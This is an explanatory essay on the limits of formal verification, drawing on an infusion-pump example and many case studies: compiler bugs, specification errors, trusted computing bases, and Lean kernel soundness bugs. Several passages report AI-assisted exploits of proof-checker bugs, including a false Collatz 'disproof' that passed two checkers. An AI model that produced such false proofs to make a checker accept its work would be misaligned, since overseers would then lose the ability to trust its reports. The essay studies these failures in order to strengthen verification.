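Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs while avoiding anything whose meaning the C standard leaves open. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

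Over three years, they reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned true. If a compiler made that mistake with `rate > MAX_RATE`, a pump could sound its alarm at a safe rate. Adding the random programs to GCC's and LLVM's test suites barely increased code coverage, even though the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed.

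CompCert did much better. Its earlier versions produced some wrong code because of mistakes in parts that the proof didn't cover, and its developer then extended the proof. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. That version lacked the kind of bug that Yang and colleagues had found in every other compiler's middle stages, which rearrange programs to make them faster.

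This is stronger evidence than seL4's record because outsiders ran the tests and used the same method on unverified competitors. But Csmith found bugs by comparing compilers, so it could have missed a mistake they all shared, although Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so these tests are no evidence of how well CompCert handles them.

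## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Anyone assessing a verified pump also has to check that its specification says what people wanted. The proof tool can't check this because the specification is its only record of their intent.

### Four mistakes in the dose routine's specification

A specification is too weak if it allows bad behaviour. For example, "the rate never exceeds the maximum" allows a routine that returns 0 for every patient. CertiK, a company that audits blockchain software, gives a less obvious example, a function that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the function could replace some elements with copies of others. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

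A specification is vacuous if nothing can satisfy its assumptions. Suppose the pump is for adults. One engineer, thinking in grams, adds a precondition that the patient's weight is at least 40,000, and another, thinking in tenths of a kilogram, adds that it is at most 3,000. No weight meets both conditions, so the proof covers no patients. The verifier will accept any postcondition, even one that sets every rate to 500.

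A specification can also be wrong in the same way as the code. Suppose nurses enter the dose in micrograms, but the requirements give the unit as milligrams. The programmer and the contract writer both multiply the dose by 1,000 to convert it. A 70 kg adult on a dose of 20, at a concentration of 1,000, should get 1.4 millilitres per hour. The code and the contract both calculate 1,400, so the pump runs at its cap of 20.0 and sounds the alarm, as the contract requires. The proof succeeds, and the patient gets about fourteen times the prescribed dose. Baumann and colleagues warn that engineers who read existing code to work out its specification risk copying its mistakes, and a language model given the same job could copy them too.

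A specification can leave out something that matters. If the contract for an infusion pump's dose routine doesn't cover air in the line, the pump can meet the contract and still push air into a patient's vein with the alarm off.

### Specification bugs in AWS's C library

Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a bounded model checker to prove memory safety and other properties of the functions in one of its basic C libraries, and published the proofs. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year adapting all 169 proofs, which cover more than 20,000 lines of code, to a second tool, and most of them to a third. They reported no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, at least three of which had been there for two years or more.

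One specification for the library's data buffers was too weak. It required usable memory only for a buffer's length (how much it holds now), when it should have required it for the whole capacity (how much it can hold). A buffer with a capacity of ten bytes, a length of zero and no memory would have passed. AWS's unit tests used the same condition, but they couldn't expose the mistake because every correct buffer also meets the weaker condition.

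Priya and colleagues found this bug indirectly. They first assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed, and their tool warned that some checks could never run. When they allowed requests to fail, as can happen on a real computer, one proof failed, which led them to the faulty condition. AWS then reviewed all its proofs that used this model checker and fixed many other problems.

Another check was vacuous because somebody had typed "and" instead of "or". The check ran only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, so it never ran. The coverage report showed this, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports are hard to interpret because some lines have a legitimate reason not to run.

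A third mistake concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. The specification instead checked whether adding the numbers would overflow. A proof for all inputs took too long, so the proof's author had limited the first number to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong check happens to give the right answer for those two values. The check would have given the wrong answer for 4,294,967,296 times itself, which overflows 64 bits although the sum doesn't.

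AWS corrected the check, but when it prepares the library for the model checker, it replaces the multiplication function with the tool's own overflow test, which the corrected specification also uses. The new proof therefore compares that test with itself and examines none of the code that customers run. A similar substitution had hidden a function that breaks the rules of C, although Priya and colleagues don't know whether this affects the library in use.

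This was only one library, and it doesn't control anything as dangerous as a pump. But AWS's method already recommended code review and coverage measurement, and these mistakes remained after both, so a supplier who offers only those two as evidence for a specification hasn't offered enough.

### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake in WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, was secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the handshake with a key reinstallation attack (KRACK). Their paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that the attack doesn't contradict the proof.

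During the handshake, a client (such as a phone) and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. The client installs the key after receiving the third message, then numbers each packet it encrypts. If it uses the same number twice with the same key, an attacker may be able to decrypt the packets. Messages can get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it doesn't receive the fourth. The client then reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering. An attacker who can intercept the traffic can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

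The proof established that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity, and both remain true during the attack. But the proof didn't model when the client installs the key, and the original standard described how to process certain messages without specifying when. A later amendment specified when, and required clients to accept the third message again even after finishing the handshake. Windows and iOS ignored the repeated message, which violated the standard but protected them from this version of the attack, though not from a related one.

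The encryption that uses the key also had a separate proof. Vanhoef pointed out in a 2017 talk on the attack that nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure when combined.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which would have hidden the KRACK attack. The proof omitted the properties of the encryption, modelled only one of the protocol's counters, and treated the handshake as a fixed sequence without the steps that reset the counters. The researchers built a more detailed model, which reproduced the attack without the patches. With two patches included, they proved that the keys stay secret and that both sides authenticate each other.

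This is much better evidence than the informal arguments for earlier fixes, which Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed in 2018. But Cremers and colleagues didn't model the code in individual products, and some Wi-Fi chips turned out to have a separate flaw that let them keep transmitting after a client had disconnected.

A pump could have the same kind of defect as WPA2. Suppose a nurses' station orders a single 5-millilitre dose, and the pump's confirmation gets lost. The station sends the order again, and the pump treats it as a new order. The patient gets 10 millilitres, even though the dose routine met its contract both times.

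### Requirements in spacecraft and aircraft accidents

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors found during late testing of two NASA spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In about half of these, the required function was present but behaved wrongly.

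Lutz then looked for the human mistakes behind the errors. Errors within a component arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind, a requirement was missing. Errors in how components interacted came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Errors that weren't safety-related came more often from the design phase.

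These figures are shares of the errors that survived until late testing, not of all the errors developers made. Earlier checks had probably removed many simple coding errors.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented the problem in 40% of them, a category that includes missing requirements. Only 10 of the 55 were ordinary programming errors, though one was in an infusion pump associated with 55 injuries and a death.

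Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is the best-known advocate of the view that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than code that fails to meet them. The evidence supports this view, but the exact proportion of accidents caused by flawed requirements depends on judgement. Leveson notes that several spacecraft accident reports blamed the software without investigating how its developers had worked. After an accident, it is also easy to think of code that would have prevented it.

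The Ariane 5 failure fits more than one class of error. The rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance software tried to convert a number that was too large for a 16-bit integer. Prokop counts this as a programming error with no missing code. It was also a requirements error, because the software was reused from Ariane 4 and assumed that the number would stay small enough. Ariane 4's flight path ensured this, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. An abstract interpreter would have warned about the overflow if engineers had given it Ariane 5's range of speeds, but it could have reported that the conversion was safe if they had given it Ariane 4's.

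The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit Leveson's view more clearly. In each, a faulty sensor led flight control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software was designed to act on a single sensor, so a proof that it followed its requirements would probably have succeeded. Prokop classes the crashes among the "unknown-unknowns", problems that a project couldn't reasonably have foreseen. That classification is hard to accept, because sensors often fail and engineers routinely ask what will happen when one does.

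### How far formalising requirements helps

Supporters of formal methods reply that writing requirements formally exposes many of these errors before anyone writes the code. Lutz recommended using formal specifications alongside ordinary written ones for this reason. seL4's specifications changed many times before the proof reached the C code, which supports this claim.

In an example from Baumann and colleagues, the manual for the PikeOS kernel describes an operation that changes a thread's priority and returns the old one. But another thread can interrupt the operation and change the priority before it finishes, so the value it returns may not be the one the caller expects. Somebody reading the manual could easily miss this, but writing a formal postcondition requires deciding which value counts as the old one. Similarly, writing a contract for the dose routine should prompt its author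 to ask what happens to a rate of 0.06 millilitres per hour.

The reply is convincing for ambiguities, contradictions and combinations of inputs that the requirements don't cover. It is weaker for things nobody thought to include. A tool can confirm that the contract defines a rate for every dose, weight and concentration, but it can't add an air detector to the list of inputs.

Prokop describes a group of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 when the planes crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic flight test would have been a better way to find the problem. The test seems more promising for an omission like this, because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the date line first.

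### Proving consequences and trying examples

The first check on a specification is to try to prove consequences that users would expect. Doctors would expect that raising the dose never lowers the rate, and this follows from the dose routine's contract. They would also expect the pump to either deliver some drug or sound the alarm whenever the dose, weight and concentration are all above zero. This doesn't follow from the contract, and a solver would produce a counterexample such as the 3 kg newborn. The check also exposes the weak specification, because "the rate never exceeds the maximum" doesn't imply that any patient will get any drug.

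Proving that a specification has the expected consequences can't reveal a problem that none of those consequences tests for. It can also miss a wrong unit. For example, the property that raising the dose never lowers the delivery rate holds even if everyone has confused milligrams with micrograms. And if the specification contradicts itself, every consequence is provable, so a long list of successful proofs would be misleading.

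The next check is to run the specification on examples. A pharmacist could supply 20 real prescriptions with the correct rate for each, and an engineer could compare these with the rates the contract gives. The prescription for the adult who should get 1.4 millilitres per hour would expose the confusion between milligrams and micrograms, provided the pharmacist worked out that rate independently.

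The examples should include wrong answers that the specification ought to reject. The weak specification, for instance, would accept a rate of 0 for the adult. In AWS's library, a buffer with a capacity of ten and no memory would have exposed the faulty condition, but the unit tests tried the condition only on correct buffers. Examples can't cover every case, and people tend to choose familiar ones, so a pharmacist on an adult ward may not think of a newborn.

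Examples are easier to run if the specification is executable. AWS wrote its specifications in C, but some used variables without first giving them a value. The model checker treated such variables as having any possible value, whereas C leaves the meaning of such code undefined. Priya and colleagues recommend writing specifications that developers can compile and run.

### Looking for vacuous proofs

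To check for vacuity, an engineer can use a solver to look for an input that satisfies every assumption. For the precondition that mixed grams with tenths of a kilogram, the solver would find none. The engineer can also replace the postcondition with "false", which no program that finishes normally can satisfy, and check that the proof fails.

CertiK found a vacuous proof about a program that creates a digital coin. The specification required that, after setup, the owner's account hold the permission to make more coins, and a prover accepted the program. As a precaution, CertiK's engineers changed the code to destroy the permission. The prover accepted the changed code too, and also accepted "false" as the postcondition.

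The mistake was in the specification of a separate library. The prover couldn't yet express the address that one library function returns, so somebody had written that the function always returns address zero. The coin program required a different address. Under that specification, setup always stopped with an error, so anything the coin program's specification required after a successful setup was trivially true. CertiK suggests leaving such a result unspecified, which makes proofs harder but doesn't introduce a contradiction.

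The prover had options that would have detected this problem. CertiK now uses them routinely but warns that they don't catch every contradiction. Priya and colleagues used a tool that flags checks that can never run. They had trouble with false warnings and with compilers that remove unreachable checks before the tool can examine them.

Passing a vacuity check shows only that the proof covers at least one case. If the dose routine's precondition were "the weight is exactly 70 kg", the proof would not be vacuous, but it would apply to very few patients. AWS's multiplication proof was too narrow in the same way, covering only two values of the first number. A reviewer should also ask which inputs the preconditions exclude, and why.

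### Planting errors in verified code

To use mutation testing on a specification, an engineer runs the proof on each mutant instead of the tests. If the proof still succeeds, either the change is harmless or the specification doesn't cover the behaviour that changed. Here are five mutants of the original dose routine:

| Change to the code | Proof that the rate never exceeds the maximum | Proof of the full contract |
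|---|---|---|
| Delete the line that applies the cap | fails | fails |
| Add the dose and weight instead of multiplying them | succeeds | fails |
| Leave the alarm off when the cap applies | succeeds | fails |
| Run at the maximum rate if the concentration is zero | succeeds | fails |
| Sound the alarm at exactly 200 as well as above it | succeeds | fails |

The four successes in the middle column show how weak the first specification is.

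Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, used this method on a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract is a shared wallet that makes a payment only if three of its owners have signed. Bugrara wrote a specification with seven rules, and the prover took 2 to 49 minutes to prove each one. Bugrara then created 32 faulty versions of the contract and checked that the prover failed to prove at least one rule for each version.

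One mutant made the payment twice, and two of the seven rules failed. Another no longer checked that the three signatures came from different owners. Five rules failed, one succeeded, and the prover ran out of time on the last. A third put the wrong value into the data that owners sign. One rule succeeded, and the prover reached its three-hour limit on the other six.

Bugrara counted these timeouts as failures because every rule had taken less than an hour on the correct program. This is reasonable for a spot check, but a timeout is weaker evidence than a counterexample because the altered code may just have been harder for the prover to analyse.

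Mutation testing can't show that the specification is right. Suppose a unit error makes both the code and the contract multiply the dose by 1,000. A mutant that removes the multiplication would be the correct program, but the verifier would reject it, and the tester would count the rejection as a success.

The choice of mutants also matters. Bugrara's specification left out how the contract sets up its list of owners, among other things. A mutant that changed the setup code could have revealed this gap, but somebody had to think of creating one. Like tests, mutation can't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot, such as one about air in the line.

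### Review by people who know the work

People who know how an infusion pump is used are the most likely to notice what its specification leaves out. A neonatal nurse would know that some patients need less than 0.1 millilitres per hour, and an anaesthetist would ask about air in the line. Few of them can read a formal specification, though, so engineers should show them its consequences and worked examples in ordinary language. Verification engineers need to review the formulas as well, because a nurse can't be expected to notice an "and" that should be an "or".

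Reviewers tend to concentrate on the requirements in front of them, so they can easily overlook missing ones. It helps to start with a separate list of ways the pump could hurt someone, such as air in the line, a blocked tube or a repeated order, and then look for the requirement that prevents each one. Lutz also recommended identifying hazards early and encouraging informal communication between teams, because many of the errors in Voyager and Galileo came from teams misunderstanding each other.

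Experts can still share a mistaken assumption, or fail to mention something because it seems too obvious. They also can't foresee everything that will happen once hospitals start using the pump. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) found that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements after deployment. A manufacturer therefore needs a way to collect reports from hospitals, correct the specification when a report reveals a gap, and repeat the proof.

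## Checking what the proof takes for granted

Suppose the dose routine's specification is right and a verifier has accepted the proof. The proof is about a mathematical model of the routine, but the patient is connected to a physical pump. The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for the proof to apply to the pump, and that nobody has proved. For a proof about the routine's C source code, the list is long:

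| Layer | What the proof assumes about the pump |
|---|---|
| Model of the language | C multiplies, converts and compares numbers the way the verifier's rules describe. |
| Compiler | The machine code applies the cap whenever the source code does. |
| Runtime and libraries | If the processor has no division instruction, the library function that replaces it divides correctly. |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs. |
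| Operating system | No other program overwrites the rate before the motor reads it. |
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe. |
| Environment | The number that arrives as the weight is this patient's weight. |

Nobody can check all of this for one pump, but researchers have examined several verified systems closely and found far more bugs in some layers than in others.

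### The unverified ends of a verified compiler

CompCert's proof covers the translation from C to machine instructions, so using CompCert removes most of the compiler from the list of things taken for granted. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what remains on that list, for the official releases and two extended versions.

The compiler's fully verified part converts a data structure representing the C program into another that lists machine instructions. Partly unverified code builds the first structure from the source text. After the verified part finishes, unverified code expands some compound instructions into simpler ones and prints everything as text, which an ordinary toolchain such as GCC then assembles and links.

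CompCert has had bugs both in reading C and in printing assembly. In one C program, a function declares a four-byte array called `t` and, on the same line, a second array as large as `t`. CompCert gave the second array three bytes instead of four, because a different `t` outside the function had three. One extended version of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which flips every bit of the result. An official version printed the inputs of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. The assembler accepted both misprints because they were valid instructions, and programs use the affected instructions so rarely that the mistakes went unnoticed for a long time.

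The proof also depends on a description of the processor, which lists the registers that each instruction overwrites. For several instructions, the list omitted a register. This seems never to have produced a wrong program, because CompCert didn't keep lasting values in those registers. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation that relied on those registers, completed every proof, and released a compiler that generated wrong code.

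Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe were in the final stage, which expands and prints instructions, and none were in the verified parts. They also know of no bugs in the places that specialists in proof assistants tend to worry about, such as the extra axioms or the tool that turns CompCert's Coq source into a runnable program. They recommend testing the printing code systematically and checking the description of the processor against real processors. This is good advice, since testing that each instruction prints correctly takes little work.

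Their paper also describes an oddity that affects the dose routine. CompCert's proof assumes that division works correctly when a processor instruction or a library function performs it. But if CompCert replaces the division with simpler instructions, its developers have to prove that the replacement is correct. The evidence for the same line of source code therefore depends on the processor, and a reviewer should ask which case applies to the pump.

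Combining two proofs can also leave a gap, because a verifier may prove the dose routine correct under one model of C while CompCert uses a slightly different one. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the seL4 kernel, gives this as a reason not to rely on CompCert for it (quoted in Monniaux and Boulmé). He prefers to compile the kernel with GCC and then prove that the machine code matches the C code.

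### lean-zip and the runtime underneath it

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so people can write a program and prove things about it in the same system. In early 2026, ten AI agents used it to build and verify lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

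kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The attacker was an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

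After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found two other bugs, though.

One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, much as the dose routine's product can wrap round in 16 bits. The program then reads its input into a 23-byte space and can overwrite the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug was in every version of Lean released until then. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because such proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

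The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded figure of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

kirancodes.me calls the absence of memory errors in the application remarkable. It is a good result, but the proofs deserve only part of the credit. Lean is designed to prevent memory errors in ordinary code, so an unverified Lean program might have done nearly as well. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, not for files that decompress to the wrong contents, so the 105 million runs are weak evidence that lean-zip's output is right.

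For that, users have to rely on the theorems, and the round-trip theorem is weaker than it looks. It would hold even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that the program compresses anything. It also doesn't cover damaged files or files compressed by other programs. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and its checksums, but someone who read only this theorem could easily overestimate what it guarantees. A June 2026 talk by the Lean team shows a later version of the theorem that replaces the one-gigabyte limit with one the caller chooses, but a program that compresses nothing would still satisfy it.

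### Operating systems and networks

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, as a hospital might do with its pump orders. The developers had verified the complicated protocols that make the copies agree when computers crash and messages get lost.

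After more than eight months of reading code and testing, Fonseca and colleagues had 16 bugs, and none was in the protocols:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| The thin layer of code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specifications, including the checks in an example program | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

Most of the 11 bugs came from wrong assumptions about how the operating system or network behaves. Verdi's developers assumed that reading from a network connection returns a whole request at once. The operating system can deliver a request in pieces, which crashed the server. After a restart, Verdi also treated any failure to open its main data file as if the file didn't exist. A temporary problem, such as too many open files, could therefore make it silently ignore saved data.

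Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer update. In a drug pump with the same flaw, a repeated copy of an earlier order could restore a patient's original dose after a doctor had halved it.

One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified source. When one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof covered the function's answer but not its memory use. A pump has far less memory than a server, so its reviewers should ask for evidence about memory use as well as correctness.

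The lack of protocol bugs in the three verified systems is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems of the same general kind and found protocol bugs in all four, 12 in total. They warn against comparing the overall numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, while the verified systems were research prototypes. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs in the layer next to the operating system.

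The faulty connecting code and tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts writes to disk and makes calls to the operating system fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share in a new system.

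### Tools that reported success after a crash

Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make an incorrect program appear verified. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output once it found a line reporting no errors. If the solver crashed, the crash message came after that line, so the tool missed it. The tool would then accept any program, even one that asserted "false", and build an executable from it.

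IronFleet came with a 64-bit solver and 32-bit supporting libraries, so the solver crashed every time it started. Fonseca and colleagues noticed the build tool's mistake because of these crashes. They also found that if a user interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files had passed.

Neither mistake was in the part of the tools that does the reasoning. If engineers plant an error in the dose routine, such as deleting its cap, and confirm that the verifier rejects it, they also guard against this kind of failure. The test should run on the computers that build the pump's software, because a crash might happen on only one of them.

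### False proofs in Lean

A fault in the reasoning is more worrying. In proof assistants such as Coq and Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel checks every proof, so a bug in the kernel can make a false theorem pass. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit one by accident, prove something false about their compiler, and not notice. That judgment is reasonable for people trying to write a valid proof, but less reassuring when a person or an AI system is searching for anything the checker will accept.

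In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

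The bug they fixed on 28 July was more serious. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Ordinary Lean files couldn't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage catches the mistake, but a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel could. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), this one worked even against comparator. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the bug report.

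The false proof had also passed a slightly old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which Kumar's proof also exploited. Bailey's project had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

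Another problem became public in September. Lean can evaluate a function by following its logical definition or by running a faster compiled version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different answers. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, while a real formal proof takes 13 million. The kernel was working as designed, because the proof included an explicit instruction to trust the compiled version. Lean's developers have since removed the mismatch.

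These mistakes were in programs, not in Lean's logic. Earlier work had shown that the logic is consistent if standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed that, for a broad class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean's logic proves exactly the same ones as this extended set theory.

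### Small kernels, second checkers and lists of axioms

The oldest defence is to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that kernels like Lean's have grown too large. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he recommends an approach that Robin Milner developed about 50 years ago, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so complete proofs don't need to be stored for another program to check.

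Supporters of storing proofs reply that anyone can then run the proofs through an independent checker. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case yours breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. But De Moura, who created Lean, sees the Collatz proof as evidence that independent checkers help, because it needed two distinct bugs to pass and an up-to-date version of the checker nanoda would have rejected it.

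De Moura has the better argument about this case, but Paulson is right to doubt that two checkers fail independently. Versions of one program written by separate teams did not fail independently either. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author carried over that part of the design. Lean's later release notes describe another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. A reviewer therefore shouldn't multiply the failure rates of two checkers, although using both is still much safer than using one.

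Lean's developers have added more checkers since then. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce that dependence, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A runtime bug like the one in lean-zip's tests is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

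A reviewer can also ask for the list of axioms behind a theorem, which Lean prints on request. For the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this list reveals a fourth axiom besides Lean's three standard ones, which amounts to assuming that the compiled code gave the right answer. Coq can likewise list assumptions and any disabled safety checks. Monniaux and Boulmé report that CompCert disables none of the checks that prevent infinite loops in definitions.

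An unfamiliar axiom may be correct, but somebody has to justify it. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who means to declare an external natural number below 10 but types "below 0" instead. No natural number is below 0, so everything becomes provable. The declaration would appear in the list of axioms, but a reader would still have to notice the mistake. Checking the list also doesn't reveal bugs in the kernel, so it complements a second checker.

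### Hardware

When Klein and colleagues published the original seL4 proof, they stated that it assumed the correctness of the compiler, the kernel's small amount of assembly code, its startup code, its cache management, and the hardware. Later proofs still assume the hardware is correct.

Processors can also leak information while working exactly as their manuals specify. To save time, a fast processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but those instructions may already have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can time later reads, work out which data the processor fetched, and from that infer a secret. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that use this effect to read memory a program has no permission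 to read.

A proof of confidentiality doesn't rule out speculative-execution attacks such as Spectre if its model has no caches and no clock. In such a model, instructions that the processor runs speculatively and then discards have no effect, so the theorem can be true while the real hardware leaks secrets. This is why seL4's information-flow proofs don't cover timing leaks.

A malicious program on a pump's wireless display might use such an attack to read patient records, but reading memory doesn't change the dose. The attacker's code must also run on the same processor, and many small processors don't execute instructions speculatively. A manufacturer could keep the dose routine and patient data on a separate, simple chip, which would be easier to justify than a shared processor that requires an argument about caches.

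Hardware can also produce wrong results, for example when a memory bit flips after the dose routine has applied the cap. Engineers address this with error-correcting memory, a second processor that compares results, or a separate device that measures the flow. These measures provide evidence about hardware faults that the software proof does not.

### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Long before these failures, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, found new versions and used the result, not because somebody has written out every logical step. One proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. The three thought that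 proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, and their mistakes would survive.

They had other objections too. Requirements start out informal, so no formal argument can show that a specification captures them. In practice, developers change the program and the specification to fit each other, so the two stop being independent checks. Real systems are full of special cases (the French railways' payroll had more than 3,000 rates of pay), and a small change could make an old proof useless. They predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program.

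Some practitioners were delighted with the article. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, was grateful to learn from it why there was no point in asking for proofs of the company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport was less impressed. According to a later note on Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the article made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a naive belief in verification, although quite a few people did hold that naive belief at the time.

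Machine-checked proof has resolved the objection about readers, at least for the individual steps. Nobody needs to read all of seL4's million lines of proof, because a program checks them. seL4 and CompCert show that the prediction about real programs was wrong. The objection about changes was partly right, because some changes to seL4 were quick to re-prove and others took a very long time.

A proof checker still cannot show that a specification matches the informal requirements. Engineers can also copy the code's mistakes into the contract, so the two may not be independent. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and a version of the social process has developed around the best-known systems. Outsiders tested CompCert with random programs and spent eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems. Their results are a better reason for confidence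 than the proofs alone.

De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers remove safeguards because they believe that a system can't fail. They quoted the designers of the Euclid programming language, who made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A pump manufacturer might similarly remove the flow sensor after proving the dose routine correct, but the pump would still need the sensor to detect a wrong rate caused by a fault in the compiler, memory or motor.

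### Fetzer's argument

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea" in the same journal. He distinguished between a program as an abstract object, about which people can prove things conclusively, and a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. Logic alone can't establish what a physical process will do, so any proof about the running program depends on claims about the machine that only experience can support. Such a proof therefore can't be conclusive.

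Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field claimed to guarantee what happens on real hardware, and that many papers carefully set out the limits of their proofs. They also pointed to existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware designs. Fetzer answered that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims, and that verifying a chip's design doesn't guarantee how the physical chip will behave. He denied having called verification useless, and said he objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees a program's performance.

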